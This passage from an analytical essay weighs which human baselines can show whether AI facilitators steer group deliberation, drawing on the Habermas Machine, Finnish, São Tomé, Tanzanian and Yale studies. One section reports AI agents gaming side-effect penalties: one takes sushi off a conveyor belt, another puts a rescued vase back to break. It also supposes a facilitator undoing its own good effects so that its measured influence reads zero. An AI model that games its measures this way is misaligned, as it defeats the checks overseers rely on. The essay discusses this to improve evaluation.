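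Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

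The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and people tend to rate longer statements more highly. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Raters who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They found no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's views or in whether they included the minority.

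These figures measure which text people preferred, and they can't be used in the formula for influence. Every group saw both statements, so no arm had only a human mediator, and we can't compare how human and AI mediation each moved a group's views. A statement that favours one side could win this comparison as easily as a balanced one, and might even win because it is persuasive.

Other experiments in the paper did measure how opinions changed. They used group agreement, the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after groups used the Habermas Machine. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In 75 more groups recruited later, members read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change.

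This is decent evidence that the machine did more than relay opinions. But the groups without mediation were recruited separately and their members never talked to each other, so they show little about an ordinary discussion without AI. Groups also converged more often toward the side that began as the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, compared with 20 to 26% for the minority.

An AI mediator may increase agreement about as much as a human mediator does. Opinions converged to a similar degree when the human mediator's statement won as when the AI's did, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that this form of mediation may produce convergence whoever does it. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the human mediator happened to write well in the rounds they won, and the members had also read the AI's statement.

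### Did the AI cause the opinion shifts?

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions with the Habermas Machine, and on five of them opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. The shared movement may have come from arguments that people in every group found convincing, or from a bias in the machine that was the same in every group.

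To tell these apart, the researchers measured which way the machine leaned, using a second language model to place each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". For each group and question, they calculated what fraction of the machine's statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then tested whether a higher fraction predicted that more members would move to that side. The slope was 0.11 (p = 0.152). In discussing this result, the researchers write that it "argues against" AI bias as the cause. They go further in the paper's summary, writing that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

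The result doesn't support such a firm conclusion. A slope of 0.11 is not obviously small. If both variables are proportions, as the description suggests, a machine with all its statements on the "agree" side would move about 5 or 6% more of a group to that side than a machine with half of them there. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.04 to 0.26, so the difference could be as high as 13%. The five shifts in the assembly were between 5 and 15 points, and three of them were smaller than 13, so the test can't rule out a bias big enough to account for those three.

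The analysis would also have trouble detecting a bias that was the same in every group. If the machine's statements on prisons leaned towards reform by the same amount in every group, every group would shift, but the prison question would contribute nothing to the slope because the lean would not vary between groups. Only differences between questions could then reveal the bias, and there were only nine questions.

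Measurement error also makes a real effect harder to find. When the researchers placed participants' own opinions on the agree–disagree line, the positions explained 41% of the variation in how those participants rated the question. Random error of this kind pulls a slope towards zero. A position on the line also doesn't measure emphasis. A statement could sit exactly in the middle and still put one side's reasons first or word them more warmly.

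A significant slope would not have proved bias either, because a group with strong arguments for a position might write opinions that move both the statement and the members towards it. Random assignment would deal with all of these problems. If half the groups in the assembly had used the Habermas Machine and the other half human mediators on the same nine questions, the difference in final opinions would have been the machine's influence relative to a person's. Shifts that appeared equally in both arms could not be attributed to something specific to the AI.

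### What the authors and their critics have said since

Tessler and colleagues described the bias check again in 2026, this time more cautiously, as an analysis that "revealed no statistical relationship". They recommend developing such measures further so that organisers can monitor an AI mediator while it is in use. They worry most about the model that predicts how each person would rank the draft statements. It may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and the final statement would then favour everyone else. They propose letting participants see and correct these predictions.

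*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences over statements, whereas other systems ask for them directly. Participants do vote, but only on statements that have already won a simulated election. Counting the real votes is therefore not enough to test for steering, because the AI has influenced which statements reach the ballot.

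Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several of their arguments. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions.

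The comparison with human mediators can't answer these objections, because the researchers paid the mediators for writing statements that the group would prefer. The machine had the same goal, so the comparison can show which was better at it but not whether a mediator should pursue it. Tessler and colleagues gave a partial reply in the original paper when they said that a group statement can record disagreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* also notes that an organiser could prompt the system to bring out points of disagreement. A human mediator paid to describe the disagreement accurately would be a useful baseline for a system prompted in this way.

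In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues also suggest that a human facilitator could use the machine to draft statements and then edit them. Many organisers might prefer this to replacing the facilitator. Testing it would require a third arm, in which a person works with the AI.

### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

The largest of these comparisons to use real moderators took place in Finland in November 2023. Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* reports that 671 people from a random sample of the population discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. The organisers randomly assigned them to meet in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on an online platform with automated moderation. Everyone received the same briefing materials and could question experts. The event followed the Deliberative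 Polling model, in which people answer a survey before and after discussing an issue in small groups but don't have to reach a joint decision.

Opinions moved in the same direction in all three arms. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that support rose for legalising cannabis and for a trial of permitting drug use, and fell for easing fuel taxes. Herne and Grönlund find "slight differences" in how far opinions moved, but conclude that the type of moderation did not affect the outcome overall.

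Having two human arms makes this design stronger than a comparison between an online AI and an in-person meeting. The difference between the in-person and Zoom arms shows the effect of going online, and the difference between the Zoom and automated arms shows the effect of replacing the moderator. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) could not separate these effects. It found that an automated online event in Japan performed on par with an earlier moderated in-person event on a similar topic. The events differed in date, participants and setting as well as moderation, so the effect of one difference could have hidden the effect of another.

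Meeting online rather than in person may not matter much by itself. In 2025 the British innovation charity Nesta randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops, half of them online, with the same core team of facilitators for both. It found no evidence that meeting in person was better. In the Finnish trial, however, the Zoom and automated arms also used different software, so the automated arm's rules for taking turns could account for some of any difference between them.

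The Finnish result is reassuring but imprecise. With about ten people per group, 671 participants make about 67 groups, or 22 per arm if the arms were equal. A comparison of group averages with 22 groups per arm has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and would often miss smaller ones. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had also predicted, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, that the arms would not differ. Failing to find a difference can't confirm that prediction unless the researchers have decided how small a difference would count as none.

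The full study was still under review in October 2026, although a technical report has been available since 2024. The conference abstract doesn't give the size of the "slight differences", which matters most for judging steering. The journal version should include it. A later trial in Nepal, also under review, used the same platform with audio only and had broadly similar results.

All three arms also had the same briefing materials and experts, so a shared shift could come from those materials, from discussion of any sort or from news about drug policy that week. The trial shows that automated moderation led people to much the same views as human moderation, but it can't show whether that outcome was neutral.

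### Automated moderation without a chatbot

The moderator in the Finnish trial was very different from AI facilitators like GPT-4o, so the trial is poor evidence about them. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform, which Stanford University developed. The platform has no character that talks to the group. Participants click a button to join a visible queue, and each speaker gets 45 seconds by default. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes receives a private prompt drawn at random from up to 20 prepared texts. Participants can vote to move to the next topic, and if they don't, the platform moves them on when the discussion has run 20% over its allotted time.

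Almost all of this can run on simple rules, but AI transcribes the discussion, flags abusive language for a human supervisor, and tracks which arguments the group has discussed least. Some of the private prompts are questions to a participant about one of those arguments. The platform has changed over the years, so the Finnish groups in 2023 may not have had every feature that Gelauff and colleagues describe.

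Studies also use different names for the moderation. Herne and Grönlund call it "automated", while *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), a study of whether automated deliberation can reproduce the effects of meeting in person, describes the moderator as "AI-assisted". Someone comparing trials should check whether the system writes its own messages, sums up what people have said or proposes options, rather than rely on the label.

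The Stanford platform does none of these in a live discussion, so it lacks several of the usual ways to steer a group. It can still influence the group through the agenda, the arguments it displays and its prompts about neglected arguments. But people write and check the arguments beforehand, and an organiser can read all of them before the event, which is impossible with the messages of a chatbot that responds to the conversation.

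The human moderators were restrained too. Under the guidelines for Deliberative Polling, moderators should not express opinions, add information, correct false statements or seek consensus, and should intervene as little as possible. Gelauff and colleagues built the platform to follow the same guidelines. Two moderators that do very little are likely to have similar effects, so the match in Finland is little evidence of how an AI that writes summaries every 90 seconds would affect a group.

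### Who the human was

"Human facilitator" describes quite different people in these studies.

| Study | Who the human was | Preparation | The job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | A randomly chosen participant | The same short instructions as the AI | Facilitate a ten-minute text chat |
| Tessler and colleagues (2024) | A randomly chosen participant | Training in writing group statements, with a bonus for success | Write one statement per round |
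| Hale and Gratch | An online crowdworker | The same short instructions as the AI, with a bonus for good deals | Step into a dispute when needed |
| Herne and Grönlund | A moderator at an organised event | Guidelines that call for restraint | Moderate small groups over a weekend |

The first three are fair tests of the AI against a beginner, and the research teams are open about this. Alsobay and colleagues liken their human arm to a meeting in which a random member facilitates. That is a realistic baseline for a team at work, where one of the members usually has to facilitate, but the result could mislead an assembly that would otherwise hire a professional.

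An AI that is said to match "the expert" may not have been compared with a human. Liu and colleagues compared their self-taught facilitator with "the expert", which was an AI facilitator with hand-written expert prompts. They report that the two matched on how heard people felt, how productive the group seemed and how well the group did the task. The study shows only that an AI can learn rules about as good as those prompts.

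Training a good facilitator takes much more than a page of instructions. *FaciliTrain* (2026), which presents a system for practising facilitation with simulated groups, says that training usually requires expert coaches, live practice partners and repeated rounds of feedback. A professional with that training would probably draw out more facts than the volunteers in the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, whose groups did barely better than groups with no facilitator. The AI's lead of 2.47 facts would then shrink and could disappear.

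The effect of using a professional facilitator as the comparison is harder to predict. Training might teach professionals to keep their own views out of the discussion, which would make an AI's lean easier to detect. But skilled facilitators also intervene more by summarising, reframing questions and challenging an early consensus, and each of these can move a decision. The same AI could therefore appear to steer less when compared with an active professional than with a silent volunteer.

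None of these trials compares an AI that writes its own messages with experienced professionals who are free to work in their usual way. Such a trial would cost more than the ones above, but not prohibitively more. At $3,000 a day, the top of the usual range for American facilitators, a professional who ran eight one-hour groups a day could cover 70 groups in nine days for $27,000. It would be better to spread the groups over several professionals, for example nine people for a day each, so that one person's habits don't shape the entire human arm.

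## How far human facilitators steer groups themselves

Nine professionals hired as a study's human facilitators would not all lead their groups to the same decision. If two of them typically differ by six points on a budget split, an AI that differs from their average by two points is unremarkable, but the same two-point difference deserves attention if the human facilitators hardly differ from one another.

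Researchers have studied human influence in two ways. Some told facilitators to back an option and checked whether the group followed, which shows whether a facilitator can steer a group deliberately. Others let facilitators work as usual and measured how much outcomes differed between them. Only the second method describes the human baseline as organisers normally run it, because facilitators in that arm aren't told to take sides.

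### When moderators take sides on purpose

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports an experiment in a politics course at Yale in 2007. The 107 students discussed their course requirements in 24 small groups, each moderated by a graduate student, and then voted by secret ballot. The result bound the whole class. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

The groups first chose between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long paper, then between a single cumulative exam and a midterm followed by a smaller final. For each 15-minute discussion, the researchers randomly assigned each moderator to stay neutral or to back a particular option. Moderators who backed an option read out short scripted arguments at the start, halfway through and at the end, and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads. In one script, for example, the moderator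 argued for the long paper by saying that three papers need three ideas and that finding ideas is the hardest part.

| Vote | What the moderator did | Students who chose the popular option | Difference from neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Stayed neutral | 34 of 41 (83%) | |
| Papers | Backed the popular option | 33 of 34 (97%) | +14 points |
| Papers | Backed the unpopular option | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | −20.5 points |
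| Exams | Stayed neutral | 46 of 49 (94%) | |
| Exams | Backed the popular option | 30 of 31 (97%) | +3 points |
| Exams | Backed the unpopular option | 20 of 27 (74%) | −20 points |

Larger percentage-point shifts towards unpopular options don't show that moderators find it easier to push a group that way, because popular options had little room to gain votes. In the neutral groups, 83% already voted for three short papers, so a moderator who backed them could add at most 17 points. This ceiling effect was stronger on the exam question, where only six points of room remained and the gain of three was not statistically significant. Measured in odds, which have no such ceiling, the effect on the first vote was larger for the popular option. Backing it multiplied the odds of a vote for it by 6.8, while backing the unpopular option multiplied the odds for that one by 2.9. But the 6.8 figure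 depends on a single dissenting student.

The 14-point effect was also partly due to chance differences between the groups. Before the discussion, 88% of the students whose moderator would back the popular option already preferred it, compared with 76% of those in neutral groups. When Spada and Vreeland controlled for initial preferences, the effect of backing the popular option fell to 7 points and was no longer significant. The effect of backing the unpopular option rose slightly, to 23 points.

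That second effect is the more reliable one, although the published margins of error are too narrow. The researchers didn't allow for clustering because they had formed the groups at random. Random assignment makes groups alike beforehand, but it doesn't make the votes within a group independent. The uncorrected interval for the 20.5 points starts barely above zero, and almost any correction would extend it below zero. The 23-point estimate is 3.4 times its standard error. If 30% of the remaining variation in votes lay between groups, that ratio would fall to about 2.4, still above the usual threshold of about 2.

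The moderators' advocacy changed votes but no decisions, because most students voted against the long paper even where moderators argued for it. On a more evenly split question, the same advocacy might have changed the outcome.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from the effect of the arguments, but it also tested a rule that involved no advocacy. The researchers randomly assigned some groups a strict rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. On the first vote, this rule raised support for the unpopular option by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator arguing for it did. On the second vote, the estimated shift was 8 points away from the popular option, which could be chance. A facilitator with no opinion could apply such a rule, and many do.

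Outside a classroom, the effect of taking sides could be larger. One of the researchers sat in on participatory budgeting meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators shout, interrupt, and warn people who criticised the city government that their projects would get no city money. The effect could also be smaller, because undergraduates may defer to graduate students more than residents defer to a facilitator they don't know.

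### How much ordinary facilitators differ

The main evidence on ordinary differences between facilitators comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, where the government held a national forum on economic priorities at 56 sites in 2004. Organisers randomly chose three or four discussion leaders for each site from a pool of public officials and people from civil society organisations. After an opening session, participants split into groups of about 15 to 20, and each leader got a group by lot. All 148 groups answered the same questions, such as whether to spend money on local clinics or on hospitals.

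In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) estimated that over a third of the variation in outcomes was associated with the leader. They could estimate this because some leaders ran more than one group.

If groups split evenly on a yes-or-no question and a third of the variation lay between leaders, a leader one standard deviation more favourable than average would raise the chance of a yes from 50% to about 79%, which is a lot. Nobody had scripted these leaders or told them which side to take.

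Part of any such share can be due to chance, though. Leaders who each run two or three groups will have different averages even if leaders have no effect. With 30 leaders and 148 groups, for example, chance alone would make differences between leaders account for about 20% of the variation. A raw share of a third would therefore overstate the true share unless the analysis corrected for this. The forum also had no groups without a leader, so its results can show that leaders differed from one another but not how far they moved groups from where those groups would have ended up without them.

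Humphreys and colleagues found that outcomes tended to match what leaders preferred, but this doesn't settle whether leaders pulled groups towards their own opinions, because the leaders were asked for their preferences about a week after the meetings. By then, a leader might have come round to the group's view, or might have reported the group's decision as a personal preference to look effective. *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error* (Imai and Yamamoto, 2010) reanalysed the data with this problem in mind.

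On the choice between hospitals and clinics, the leader's stated preference appeared to move groups by 50 percentage points. That conclusion is guaranteed to hold only if leaders' stated preferences differed from their earlier ones at most about 14% of the time. On the choice between better roads and public transport, the limit was 0.2%. For one question about roads, Imai and Yamamoto found that the effect may have been negative, but they had to estimate the leaders' opinions from a survey of ordinary citizens.

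Humphreys and colleagues had anticipated the objection. According to Spada and Vreeland, they answered that leaders would have to be strange to influence the meeting so much and also be so easily influenced by it. That combination may not be so strange, since a leader could shape a discussion by choosing whom to call on, without caring about the result, and later come to agree with what the group decided. The finding that leaders differ holds either way, because it doesn't use their stated opinions.

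An experiment in Tanzania found much less influence. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-day event in 2015 on how the country should use its newly discovered natural gas. The researchers randomly assigned facilitators and about 370 citizens, drawn from a national sample, to 25 discussion groups of about 15. This time they recorded the facilitators' opinions beforehand. For every unit by which a facilitator leaned towards a policy, participants' later views moved by 0.02 units, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.07. The narrow interval makes it unlikely that facilitators moved participants much towards their own views.

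The Tanzanian facilitators had training and instructions to stay mostly passive. Groups had balanced briefing materials and did not have to agree, and participants gave their final answers privately, by phone, some weeks later. In São Tomé the outcome was the group's collective answer. A leader can affect that answer without persuading anyone, if members keep quiet about views the leader seems to dislike or the leader exaggerates how far the group agreed. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but they can't show whether the training, the private answers or something else explains their different results.

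Sandefur and colleagues tested only whether facilitators' opinions mattered. Facilitators may also affect a group in ways unrelated to their opinions about gas, such as by rushing the discussion or letting the loudest member keep talking. Each facilitator led only one session per topic, so the researchers couldn't separate a facilitator's effect from that of the group. Overall, differences between groups were not significant, which suggests that differences between facilitators were small too. An older experiment, cited by Spada and Vreeland, also found no robust difference in policy views between groups with passive moderators and groups with active ones when all the moderators kept their opinions to themselves.

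### The human baseline is a range of people

A human baseline depends on which facilitators it includes. In the bus example, panels averaged 54% for buses with human facilitators and 56% with an AI. Suppose three people each ran a third of the human-facilitated panels, and their panels averaged 50%, 53% and 59%. If the first two had split the panels equally without the third, the baseline would have been 51.5%, and the AI's measured influence would have been 4.5 points instead of 2, even though the AI was the same.

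Running more panels with the same three people gives a better estimate of what those three do, but the city wants to know about facilitators it might hire. If one excellent professional leads every human-facilitated group, the trial compares the AI only with that professional, however many groups take part. How many facilitators a trial needs depends on how much they differ, and the São Tomé result would call for far more than the Tanzania result.

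In the bus example, suppose that the splits chosen by human-facilitated panels have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a third of the variance lay between facilitators, as in São Tomé, the average splits of two randomly picked facilitators would typically differ by about 6.5 points. The AI's 2 points would then be well within the normal range for human facilitators. If facilitators differed as little as the Tanzanian ones seem to have, the same 2 points would set the AI apart from them.

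Who the facilitators are matters as much as how many a study samples. The leaders in São Tomé were officials and activists, some of whom presumably had a stake in how the country spent its money. The four-arm trial of GPT-4o sampled many facilitators, but all of them were beginners.

### Can a facilitator be impartial?

Professional facilitators tend not to claim full neutrality. In Involve's *Q&A*, Dom Ward, who has facilitated national climate assemblies for this British participation charity, calls it a myth that facilitators have no views of their own. Ward's standard is that a facilitator shouldn't favour one proposal over another but should step in when someone is being hurt or ignored. Staying impartial takes more self-control than it may seem to, because participants can take a nod for agreement, as Ward had to learn. Nodding was one of the few tools the Yale researchers gave their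 partisan moderators.

Critics can still object that a facilitator who acts impartially may end up helping one side. The turn-taking rule at Yale treated every student alike but helped the minority on the first vote. *Opening the black box*, a conversation about facilitation, gives the practitioners' answer that without a facilitator the power dynamics remain and nobody is there to challenge them. This is a good reason to have a facilitator, but it also implies that facilitators do change what happens and are supposed to.

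The usual reply is that organisers can keep the problem small through training, scripts and rotation. The Tanzanian result supports training, at least when combined with other measures. Spada and Vreeland found no differences between their 12 moderators and credit the scripts, but with only 24 groups they could have detected only large differences. They recommend assigning moderators at random, which makes it harder for outside interests to target a facilitator and tends to cancel out individual leanings. They also suggest finding out moderators' views beforehand, pairing moderators who disagree, and warning participants that a moderator may influence them.

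These measures mainly reduce the effect of differences between facilitators. They do much less about a bias that all the facilitators share, and some could create one, since a slanted script would affect every group that uses it. Spada and Vreeland suspect that professional training gives moderators a shared preference for consensus. They suggest this might explain why opinions tend to polarise in laboratory groups without moderators but not in Deliberative Polls, which have them. The idea is speculative, because those settings differ in many other ways, but if such a preference exists, rotating the moderators would not remove it. Rotation also does little for a city that convenes a single panel, because that panel gets one facilitator and any bias that person has.

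A shared lean can also come from the client. For *Holding this space* (Parry, 2024), researchers interviewed 25 practitioners who design and run citizens' juries and similar forums. Several had faced pressure from the authority that hired them. One described officials who feared that a jury would say no and wanted at least a maybe; the practitioner refused to engineer an outcome. Others described arguments over which experts would speak and attempts to rewrite the citizens' final report, in one case with a threat to withhold payment. Parry concludes that practitioners can and do push back. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional network, so the interviewees may be more scrupulous than most. These interviews also can't show how often the pressure succeeds.

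Changing the facilitator would not help against such a client, because each facilitator would work with the same experts and brief. If the client also wrote the AI's instructions, the human-led and AI-led groups could lean the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the steering.

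## Comparing with fixed briefing materials or opinions before discussion

If both sides can read the briefing before the panel meets, a client who wants a particular answer has less room to arrange it. This is one reason to compare an AI with a fixed text rather than with a person. But people's opinions before the briefing, their opinions after it, and a discussion that starts from it are three different baselines.

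Suppose members of the bus-and-park panels privately wanted to give buses 45% of the budget before the event. A separate sample that reads a briefing and votes without meeting averages 49%. Panels that discuss the question using the same briefing, without AI, settle on 53%. The AI panels, where the AI puts the question in its own words, average 56%.

| Baseline | Share for buses | AI minus baseline | What the difference contains besides the AI's framing |
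|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own opinions before the event | 45% | +11 points | New information, the discussion, events in the news, and the switch from private answers to a group decision |
| People who read the briefing and vote without discussion | 49% | +7 points | The discussion, and the switch from private answers to a group decision |
| Groups that discuss from the briefing | 53% | +3 points | Any help the AI gives in running the discussion, and any facts that only the AI or only the briefing supplies |

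Only the comparison with groups that discuss from the briefing comes close to testing how the AI frames the question. An experimenter can bring it closer by giving every group the same fact sheet and posting passages from the briefing in the briefing groups' chat when the AI would have written. The remaining difference between the groups then comes mostly from what the AI wrote.

### Opinions before the discussion

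Opinions before the event are easy to collect and require no extra groups. However, the change from one survey to the next includes the effects of everything that happened in between. In the facial-recognition trial, for example, opinions shifted even without AI.

The American climate deliberation in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* had a better check, a comparison group of 661 people who only filled in the questionnaires. The 962 participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions between August and September 2021. On the most polarised questions, the comparison group hardly moved, except that some people with extreme views drifted towards the middle. This was probably regression to the mean, since an extreme answer is often partly a fluke and the same person's next answer tends to be milder. The difference between the two groups still combines the effects of the briefing,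 the experts, the discussion and the automated moderator.

Individual answers can also be very unstable. In the Tanzanian gas experiment, Sandefur and colleagues found that people who were one standard deviation more favourable to exporting gas in the first interview were only 0.007 standard deviations more favourable in the follow-up, controlling for treatment. For cash payments to households, the figure was 0.19. Random errors cancel out in an average over many people, but a before-and-after comparison of a single panel could be mostly noise.

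The way a group reaches its decision can also create a shift. If five members privately want to give buses 40, 40, 40, 60 and 70% of the budget, their average is 50%. If the majority gets its way, the panel decides on 40%, ten points lower, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing private answers before and after the discussion, as the charity trial did, avoids this.

The most serious problem with measuring influence from initial opinions is that people are supposed to learn from a discussion. In the four-arm trial of GPT-4o, every member initially favoured Myloria, although Eldoron was the better city. By this measure, a facilitator would have had no influence if all its groups chose Myloria, and the largest influence possible if it helped them all discover Eldoron. Penalising every departure from initial opinions would therefore reward a facilitator for keeping groups from learning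 which city was better.

Initial opinions are still useful for adjusting another comparison. The experimenter can subtract the change in the baseline groups from the change in the AI groups:

(56 − 45) − (53 − 45) = 3 points

In a randomised trial, this estimates the same influence as the simple subtraction, but corrects for chance differences between the arms' initial opinions. A regression that controls for initial opinions usually gives a more precise estimate. If a panel's initial average and its decision have a correlation of 0.7, the regression leaves about half the variance (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), which improves precision about as much as doubling the number of panels. If opinions are as unstable as they were on gas exports, it improves precision by almost nothing.

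### Starting state or inaction

Researchers have faced a similar choice in trying to stop AI agents from causing side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to complete a task without needless damage, such as carrying a box across a room without breaking a vase. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

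total reward = task reward − β × (distance of the current state from the baseline state)

The number β sets how heavily side effects count. The agent's behaviour also depends on the baseline state.

One possible baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to avoid being penalized for damage when the customer ate it. In a discussion, the starting state is the participants' initial opinions. If Anna persuades Ben with a good argument, a facilitator with this baseline is penalized for Ben's change of mind, and could avoid the penalty by changing the subject before Anna finishes.

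The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. For a facilitator, this corresponds to a group that discusses without AI, with or without a briefing. This baseline no longer penalizes the facilitator when Anna persuades Ben, because she would probably have persuaded him anyway.

But the inaction baseline creates another bad incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, a vase will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless the agent rescues it. The agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, a facilitator could earn a reward for drawing out a private fact and then talk the group back to the split it would have chosen without that fact, so that its measured influence on the decision would be zero.

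Krakovna and colleagues recommend a third option, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty counts each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. An experimenter could approximate this by randomly withholding some of the messages an AI was about to send and comparing the groups' decisions, since nobody can replay a real discussion with one message missing. The experimenter would need to follow each group to the end, because a message's effect may not appear until ten minutes later.

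With stepwise inaction, the agent has no incentive to undo delayed harm it has already set in motion, as Flo explains in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*. A facilitator that had posted a misleading summary would have no reason to correct it.

These incentives matter only if someone uses the score to train or choose a facilitator. A single measurement creates no incentive to cheat, but a developer who keeps rewriting a prompt until the measured shift disappears may end up with a facilitator that offsets the effects of its own good work.

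Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, applied the same reasoning to the systems that choose what people see online. They call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline because people's preferences change naturally, and they don't want a system that works to keep them fixed. Their penalty therefore combines initial preferences with a second baseline, the preferences users would develop if they saw random recommendations. In a simulation, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 on the researchers' scale, but the value of what users chose, judged by their initial preferences, rose from about zero to 6.21. The simulated users followed simple rules, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

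### Reading without discussing

The Tanzanian experiment is the best evidence that discussion can change people's views a lot, so people who read a briefing and then vote alone may be a poor stand-in for discussion groups. Of the 2,001 adults surveyed, 301 watched a balanced video of about 30 minutes on the arguments over natural gas. Another 401 watched the video and were also invited to the deliberation, which most of them attended. The rest received neither. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each treatment moved people relative to those in areas where nobody saw the video.

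| Outcome | Video only | Video and invitation to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

The video alone produced more than a third of the gain in knowledge but almost none of the change in opinion. On exports, the 95% interval for the video runs from about −0.16 to +0.12, which excludes an effect as large as that of the full treatment. The paper's text puts the effect on social spending at about 0.3, but its results table lists 0.13. The IGC, a research centre that helped fund the study, reports that the share of people who preferred social services to infrastructure rose from 61% to 71%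 with deliberation.

This human-facilitated event turned citizens against cash payments without any AI. If an experimenter had run it with an AI facilitator and compared the participants with people who only watched the video, the AI would have appeared to cause that shift.

Sandefur and colleagues attribute the effects to deliberation itself, but participants also travelled to Dar es Salaam, questioned experts and spent two days on the subject. People watched the video straight after the first interview, before the event took place, so they had longer to forget it. The experiment therefore shows that a short briefing was a poor substitute for the whole event, but not how much of the difference came from the small groups.

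*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) isolates the effect of formal discussion. In a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, half the participants first discussed expanding an airport, while the other half first discussed sharing tax revenue between towns. Halfway through, everyone had prepared for the same event but only half had discussed the airport, so comparing the halves at that point removes the effect of preparation. J-PAL, a research centre that publishes summaries of randomised trials, reports that the formal discussions changed attitudes. The same design would work for an AI facilitator, which could lead the airport discussion in some groups and the revenue discussion in others.

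Older evidence points the other way. Goodin and Niemeyer's 2003 case study of a citizens' jury found that attitudes changed most before the formal deliberation began. The case study had no control group, as *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) notes. Preparing for a jury may also involve much more thought than watching a half-hour video.

Minozzi and colleagues ran an experiment on immigration reform with 402 constituents of two US senators. One arm had access to information and videos but could skip them. A second had to work through the same material alone and consider the trade-offs. The third discussed it in moderated online groups for 45 minutes to an hour. Compared with optional material, working through it alone raised scores by 3.3 percentage points and group discussion raised them by 5.8, averaged over 41 survey questions about benefits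 such as satisfaction, knowledge and trust.

Those questions didn't measure which policies people chose, so the experiment can't show steering. It does show that a briefing people have to study and one they can skip are different baselines. Compared with people who could skip the material, those who had to study it alone scored 7 points higher on a factual quiz, and the discussion groups scored 4 points higher. An experimenter who emails a briefing and assumes that everyone reads it may be comparing the AI with people who didn't read it. The discussion groups also had to meet at a fixed time, so their members may have differed from people who could answer a survey whenever they liked. Minozzi and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for the differences they had measured.

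### How organisers balance a briefing

Organisers of Deliberative Polls usually recruit an advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue. Staff draft a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each option, and people from opposing sides check it for mistakes, missing arguments and loaded wording. Staff then revise it until the committee accepts it as fair. In Tanzania, the panel that approved the video script included researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties.

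This process is good at catching arguments that one side would call distortions, but less good at catching assumptions that the whole committee shares, including those behind the list of options. Sandefur and colleagues worked with a Tanzanian think tank to convene experts and political leaders, who helped choose the six topics for the polling. Citizens could weigh the arguments on each topic, but a topic that interested villagers and not the experts was unlikely to be chosen.

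Whoever prepares a briefing also has to choose the experts. The researchers based the economic case for exporting gas on private meetings with economists at institutions such as the IMF, the World Bank and the Bank of Tanzania. An ecologist might have started by asking whether to extract the gas at all. Participants moved towards the economists' view on exports but still wanted to spend the money rather than save it, so they didn't simply adopt the experts' views. They also didn't simply follow the country's elite, who were less keen on exports than ordinary citizens were.

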